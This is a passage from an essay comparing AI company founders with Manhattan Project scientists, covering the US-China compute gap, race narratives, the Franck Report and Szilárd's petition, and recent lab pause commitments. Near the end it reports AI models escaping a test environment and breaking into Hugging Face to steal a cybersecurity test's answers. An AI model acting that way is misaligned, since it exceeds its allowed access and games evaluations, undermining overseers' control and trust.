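The founders now talk most about China, and here the evidence is mixed. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, used satellite photographs to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. From the cooling equipment on the roofs they worked out how much power the computers inside could draw, and from Huawei's sales they inferred which chips were there. The working buildings have the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee,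 and Cottier and Bye expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028. The gap in chipmaking is wider still. Huawei will produce about 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

China's models have been much closer to the frontier than its data centres. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead at three to six months until recently and now expects it to be nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives the same upper figure. China has one clear advantage, its rapid construction of power plants, which Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think could narrow the gap. But Huawei already has plentiful electricity at Horinger and is short of good chips.

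China is therefore a real competitor, unlike Germany after 1942. It is much less clear that China is racing to build AGI, or that it could win such a race with so little computing power. Anyone can now buy satellite images of a rival's data centres, so the founders have less excuse for ignorance than the Allies had. But the images can't show what a government intends or how efficiently its engineers use their chips.

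Some writers think talk of a race has helped to create one. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared how officials and internet users in the United States and China discussed R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling the model AI's "Sputnik moment". DeepSeek had trained R1 on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. US officials took its success as a reason for more controls, while Chinese state media took it as proof that the controls had failed and that Chinese companies should innovate on their own. Each side's response then gave the other more evidence of a race.

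Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that AI companies have an interest in the story that there is a race. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplied data to AI developers, attended President Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". A race that people talk themselves into is still real, but this evidence suggests that they could end it more easily than Britain could have come to terms with Hitler.

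It may also be impossible for any country to win the race permanently. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes the idea that one country can achieve lasting dominance in AI. If it is right, a nine-month lead matters less than the founders suppose, and falling behind is less disastrous. Amodei's fear that an autocracy could use better AI for conquest depends on the opposite view, that a fairly short lead could be decisive.

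### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Her examples include a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the present race "Manhattan Project 2". She finds one part of the analogy helpful. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) can similarly decide alone to release a model. But a released model does its harm later and indirectly, through the many people who misuse it. Gibbons wants to gain time for the government to deal with such threats, an aim at odds with a crash programme.

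*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), similarly warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

The historian Adam Tooze raised a different objection in the *Financial Times* in October 2026. He says that "political economy" separates AI from the Manhattan Project, in a passage reprinted in *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026). A government ran the bomb programme. In the article's Arabic edition, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), he writes that AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms, and that its leading figures are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe, people immediately suspect them of seeking regulation that would protect their own position. Tooze also repeats a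 colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

Gibbons's criticism applies mainly to people who want to imitate the Manhattan Project. Belfield uses the project as a warning, so much of what she says supports him. Tooze's point is harder to fit into Belfield's argument. Companies competing for customers and investors can race without being mistaken about a foreign enemy, and they would probably continue if China stopped tomorrow. Unlike the race with Germany, the race among the American companies is real, and the founders helped start it.

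### What each company added

DeepMind started earliest and had the fewest competitors, so any speed-up it caused was probably the least likely to have happened anyway. Its most public success was AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champions Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in May 2017. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called these matches China's "Sputnik moment". In July 2017 the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It must have been preparing the plan before the second match, so AlphaGo was at most one cause among several. Still, DeepMind, whose founders worried about an arms race, may have helped spur on China, one of the main competitors.

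OpenAI bid up the price of researchers. It paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still purely a nonprofit. But its larger contribution was to show that scale worked. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's loss, *L*, which is lower the better it predicts the next piece of text. When they chose the size of the model well for the available computing power, *C*, they found approximately

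*L* ∝ *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵

Ten times the computing power thus lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. This modest improvement continued predictably over many orders of magnitude, so anyone with enough money to train a larger model could estimate how much lower its loss would be. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It could perform many tasks after seeing only a few examples. Kaplan, McCandlish, Dario Amodei and GPT-3's first author, Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic as a more careful company. By then they had done about as much as anyone to make large models attractive.

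Ord thinks one of the most important secrets about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Governments had hesitated to spend heavily on something that might never work. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, had a similar effect on AI companies. It made Google hurry, although OpenAI's founders had wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. *The New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In February 2023 Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing, and Google announced its own, Bard. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

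The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's handling of its first model. According to its *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. The company released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. Waiting was a real sacrifice, because OpenAI took the lead with the public. But the delay could have held back the chatbot boom by only about half a year, until ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic's existence may also have hastened ChatGPT's release. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out after a rumour that Anthropic was developing a chatbot.

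### Weeks, months or years

Nobody has measured how much sooner AGI will arrive because of these companies. The available numbers are guesses that people concerned with AI safety exchanged online, mostly in 2023, and they differ enormously.

One such guess was that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. If it attracted an extra $10 billion to a field that was investing $200 billion to $500 billion, it raised investment by 2 to 5 per cent, which might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and the final range allowed for other effects. Another person accepted the $10 billion but guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because they thought the money would go more directly into AGI than most AI investment. A critic of Anthropic blamed its existence for three to five months of acceleration, on the assumption that OpenAI would have released its models later without a competitor. One participant guessed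 that the AI safety movement as a whole, including its part in starting the laboratories, had brought AGI forward by five years, and another was surprised that the guess was so low.

These figures measure different things. A company that releases a product three months early has not necessarily brought AGI forward by three months, because research would have continued in the meantime. ChatGPT also alerted governments and the public, and if they respond with regulation, the release might even delay AGI somewhat.

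Defenders of the founders go further and argue that an early start gave people more time to study AI before AGI. Chips would have kept getting cheaper even if nobody had tried to build large language models, so a later start would have led to faster progress. If the founders brought the start of serious work forward by ten years but AGI by only four, people would have six more years to study increasingly capable models. Whether this is plausible depends on what was holding the field back. If it was mainly hardware, others would have caught up quickly, but if it was a shortage of people willing to spend years and fortunes on an unfashionable idea, the founders moved the date by much more. The extra years also help only if researchers improve AI's safety faster than its capabilities.

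### How followers catch up

A leader's progress also helps everyone behind it move faster. In 1940 Soviet physicists concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator. In 1943 their spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. The physicists reconsidered and came up with Szilárd's lattice almost at once. By 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet programme, was reviewing about 3,000 pages of documents. Ord writes that historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

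Ord expects important ideas in AI to leak within two months to two years, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. A company that plans to get ahead first and then use its lead to work on safety may therefore have almost no lead to use.

An AI company can learn from a rival without a spy, through distillation. It sends the rival's stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. The company never sees the stronger model's inner workings, but it avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers.

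According to Parekh, three things helped Chinese companies stay close to the frontier: training their models on the outputs of the best American ones, using Nvidia chips smuggled into China, and renting Nvidia chips in data centres just outside it. In November 2026 the US government and the American companies acted against all three. If the gap does grow to nine months, that will suggest that China stayed close largely by relying on American models and chips.

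This matters for the founders' claim that rivals would advance nearly as fast without them. A competitor six months behind may be able to build the next model alone, or it may be that close only because it copies the leader. If it is copying, a leader that speeds up to stay ahead of China also speeds China up. Amodei can answer that this is a reason to cut off China's access to chips and model outputs, not to stop building, and the recent restrictions will test that answer. Chinese companies may also respond to the restrictions by learning to do without American technology. Huawei, which the first Trump administration tried to cripple, is now central to China's AI effort.

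### Safety-minded rivals

Szilárd and Fermi argued bitterly about secrecy but built the first reactor together. Britain and the United States feared the same enemy and became partners instead of racing each other to build the bomb. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also share a fear, but they became competitors. Each new company hired from the same small group of researchers, found new investors, and gave the existing companies another reason to hurry.

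Each also divided the influence that was supposed to justify the extra speed. If one careful company has a 30 per cent chance of deciding how the world handles AGI, three have less than a 90 per cent chance between them, because they take much of that influence from one another. A newcomer does some good if it displaces a less careful company. Amodei, who no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, believes he has done this. But OpenAI's founders believed the same about Google when they started, and Google has since become one of Anthropic's largest investors.

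## Whether those who build a technology can restrain it

Someone who has sped up a dangerous technology may still hope to control how people use it. Szilárd hoped to do so in 1945, but by then the Army owned the bomb he had helped to make. The founders of the AI companies think they are better placed to control theirs, because they run the organisations that build the models.

### Rotblat's departure

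Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British mission because he wanted to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave. Security officers had a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He easily refuted it, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

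Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Lanouette (2009), in *Scientists and Politicians*, mentions one other departure, by the chemist Harold Urey in the spring of 1945, once Germany's defeat was clear. Almost everyone else stayed. The reason Rotblat heard most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. The colleagues who gave it thought the debate about the bomb's use should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives and put off the debate until peacetime. Some agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought even these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide.

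### The Franck Report

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago turned to the question of Japan. A committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilárd, completed a report for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, on 11 June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began from the premise that the secret would not last. Scientists abroad knew the basic physics, and other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.) The report also argued that having more bombs would not make the United States safe, since an enemy could hide bombs in major American cities and explode them all at once.

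The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would be unwise whether or not countries could agree to control nuclear weapons. If agreement was possible, an American attack might ruin the chance of it, because few would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. If agreement was impossible, the attack would start an arms race, and the United States would do better to delay that race while it increased its lead.

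On the hopeful view, the committee recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then still use it on Japan if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. On the pessimistic view, even a demonstration might be premature. But the committee admitted that without one, the public might not support further work, and other countries might start racing anyway, based on leaked information.

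Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, but an aide misled him, according to the Nuclear Museum, and he did not see Stimson. Four of the bomb's builders who advised the government's committee on the weapon then rejected the report's advice. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Chicago scientists' exclusion from power therefore explains only part of their failure.

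### The petition of July 1945

Szilárd had also been trying to reach the President. Roosevelt died before he could read a new letter of introduction from Einstein, and Truman's office sent Szilárd to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Szilárd proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) recounts that Byrnes thought this undesirable and disliked Szilárd's "desire to participate in policymaking".

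Szilárd then organized a petition. His first version opposed using the bomb at all, but he toned it down to win more signatures. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test. Its 70 signers included Szilárd and Eugene Wigner, and many of the others were junior chemists, physicists and research assistants. They asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. They warned that setting a precedent for using the bombs might open "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale", and argued that America's lead obliged it to show restraint.

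Truman never saw Szilárd's petition. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves insisted that it go through official channels, so Szilárd gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August. Stimson was away by then, and his assistant filed it as secret. At Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, military authorities stopped an earlier version from circulating. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating the petition. Lanouette counts 155 signers across all versions. Many other workers could not have signed because Groves's rules kept them from knowing that they were making a bomb.

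Even if Truman had read the petition, he might not have acted on it. On 26 July the Allies published terms of surrender at Potsdam, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could have argued that this met the signers' first request, although the terms left the Emperor's future unclear and did not mention the atomic bomb. Szilárd had not always opposed using the bomb. In January 1944 he had written to Vannevar Bush that political action to control the world's uranium would hardly be possible unless the bomb had been used in the war and the public had grasped its power.

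### What the scientists won, and two lessons

The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak publicly. Szilárd and others campaigned in the press and in Congress against leaving atomic energy to the military, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge. According to Palladium, an irate Groves suspected Szilárd of writing the act. But the act did not give scientists control, and Lanouette notes that a military committee it also created came to dominate weapons policy. The international control that the Franck committee most wanted never came about.

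According to Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied these failures in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* and concluded that only the people who make the decisions can count on shaping them. Leaders may ignore even a famous expert who has a good argument and can get a meeting. Their best example is Niels Bohr, who wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to prevent an arms race. Bohr met both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, and Roosevelt told him he agreed. The next month the two leaders secretly resolved to tell the Soviets nothing and to put Bohr under surveillance. Ord points out that Bohr's plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies already had the secrets.

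Langosco accepts only the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in. A reader of that review objected that scientists no more influential than Bohr had helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because governments' interests happened to fit their advice. Lanouette thinks scientists often do best by founding institutions that affect policy indirectly, as Szilárd did with the Council for a Livable World, which raises money for Senate candidates who favour arms control.

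Burja and Lerangis's lesson is the most favourable to the founders of AI companies, because it suggests that Szilárd's mistake was to build the bomb for someone else. Palladium asks whether he would have kept control if he had run his own Manhattan Project, or "simply lost a bigger fight".

### How much the founders control

The founders argue that, unlike the scientists of 1945, they don't need to petition anyone. A chief executive can delay a model, turn down a contract or stop a training run. But this power varies among the companies. DeepMind's founders gave up ultimate control when they sold it to Google, and in 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had rejected their long campaign for more independence.

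In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. The board's legal power was not enough to control the company, because the employees and Microsoft could have rebuilt much of it elsewhere.

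### Withholding a model or a discovery

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos, from general release, a decision that did not require military or government approval. The model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades in widely used software. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of companies and organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

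Anthropic did not keep control of the limit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the disclosure pushed the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. By the summer Anthropic had two successor models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it suspended access to both for several weeks to comply with export controls. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because they found similar capabilities in it. Anthropic's restraint thus gave defenders a useful few months before a rival caught up, but it did not give Anthropic lasting control.

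Anthropic and OpenAI have since issued a joint statement about weaknesses their AI models had helped find in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. They announced no pause in the research, although *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency had asked for one. The arrangement resembles the physicists' voluntary secrecy of 1940, with the advantage that the main rivals have joined. It also costs the companies fairly little, since they can keep selling the models. But as the Franck committee warned, such secrecy gains little time when others can repeat the work.

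### Refusing a customer

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company permit all lawful uses. The Pentagon argued that it had no interest in illegal surveillance, that laws and its own policies already governed such uses, and that a private supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Dario Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law did not yet account for AI's ability to combine scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

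Amodei refused Hegseth's final demand in late February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding them probably illegal retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington left in place a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts.

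The Pentagon's position was close to Byrnes's view in 1945 that building a weapon gives nobody the right to make policy. That view has some democratic force, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. The dispute also showed that founders, unlike Szilárd, can keep their work from a government that wants it and challenge the government in court. But within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its contract ruled out the same two uses, while accepting the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic could refuse to take part, as Rotblat had, but it couldn't decide what the military would do with AI.

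Google's history suggests that such refusals may not last. DeepMind's founders reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling to Google in 2014. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Demis Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing its new principles.

### Promising to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise was meant to prevent the kind of race that has since developed among safety-minded companies. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it would have to concede that the rival was both ahead and trustworthy. In July 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,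 signed a statement that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model.

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of 2023 committed it to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published comparable frameworks, which is some of the better evidence that a leading company can set standards. In February 2026, in the same week as its final confrontation with the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic envisages a delay if it both leads the field and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

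Kaplan reasonably argues that if a company in second place stops, the leader goes on and the world loses a careful competitor. But competitors were already racing in 2023, and a promise to stop was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when it had much to lose by stopping. If companies copy one another's good standards, they may copy weaker ones too.

OpenAI has also pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" risk level in its safety policy, until it has better controls. In July 2026 it disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several outside experts told *Fortune* that this might have crossed the threshold. OpenAI did not confirm this, but it shut down the unreleased model involved, and Altman said the incident had forced the company to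 pause training. The founders can therefore stop temporarily after an alarming incident, but none of the three companies has shown that it would stay stopped while its rivals continued.

### Asking for a common limit

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, and more than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day. They warned that automated AI research might make capabilities grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier". The signers included Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

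The 1945 petition came after the scientists had finished the bomb, and three weeks before Hiroshima. *Pacing the Frontier* came before the event its signers fear, and nobody could keep it from the President. Its signers have far more power than Szilárd's had, but they asked for less. Szilárd's signers wanted Truman to hold back the bomb under stated conditions, while the signers of 2026 wanted help making a later slowdown possible. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

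Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would do better by racing, whatever the others did, so even a sincere agreement would collapse without penalties. The signers' account suggests an easier problem. If each company would rather slow down with the others than race ahead alone, it needs only good evidence that the others are slowing too. Inspectors who could verify the size of training runs might then help a great deal. But investors may value winning more than the signers do, and a single company determined to win no matter what would turn the problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

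China is the hardest country to include in an agreement to slow down. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Amodei published an essay in September urging companies to slow down, and that other major developers backed him. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". This suspicion is understandable, because the companies asking for restraint are ahead and Amodei has also called for denying China chips. Bohr, by contrast, wanted in 1944 to offer the Soviets openness first, to earn the trust that an agreement would need.

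### Coxon's resignation

The essay appeared soon after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had come to Anthropic from OpenAI, resigned in early September. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

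Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had spent only four months at Anthropic and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he expected the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had a stake in OpenAI.

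Rotblat left because the rival he feared had dropped out of the race, whereas Coxon's rivals were still competing and he did not accept that as a good enough reason to continue. Coxon could also say so publicly, and Axios counted more than 115 million views of his post. Two senior colleagues agreed with much of the post but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

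Groves restrained the scientists of 1945 with secrecy, surveillance and the chain of command. Truman could have granted Szilárd's petition with a single order, at no cost to investors. The staff of the AI companies can publish their fears, and their employers may even endorse them, but financial pressure now imposes some of the restraint that Groves did. In June Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and by September it was reportedly seeking a valuation of close to $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing its own offering. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may legally put its mission ahead of profit, but a long pause would still cut its revenue, reduce the value of its employees' shares and make it harder to pay for the computers it needs to remain at the frontier. The damage could spread well beyond one company, because roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market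 is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.
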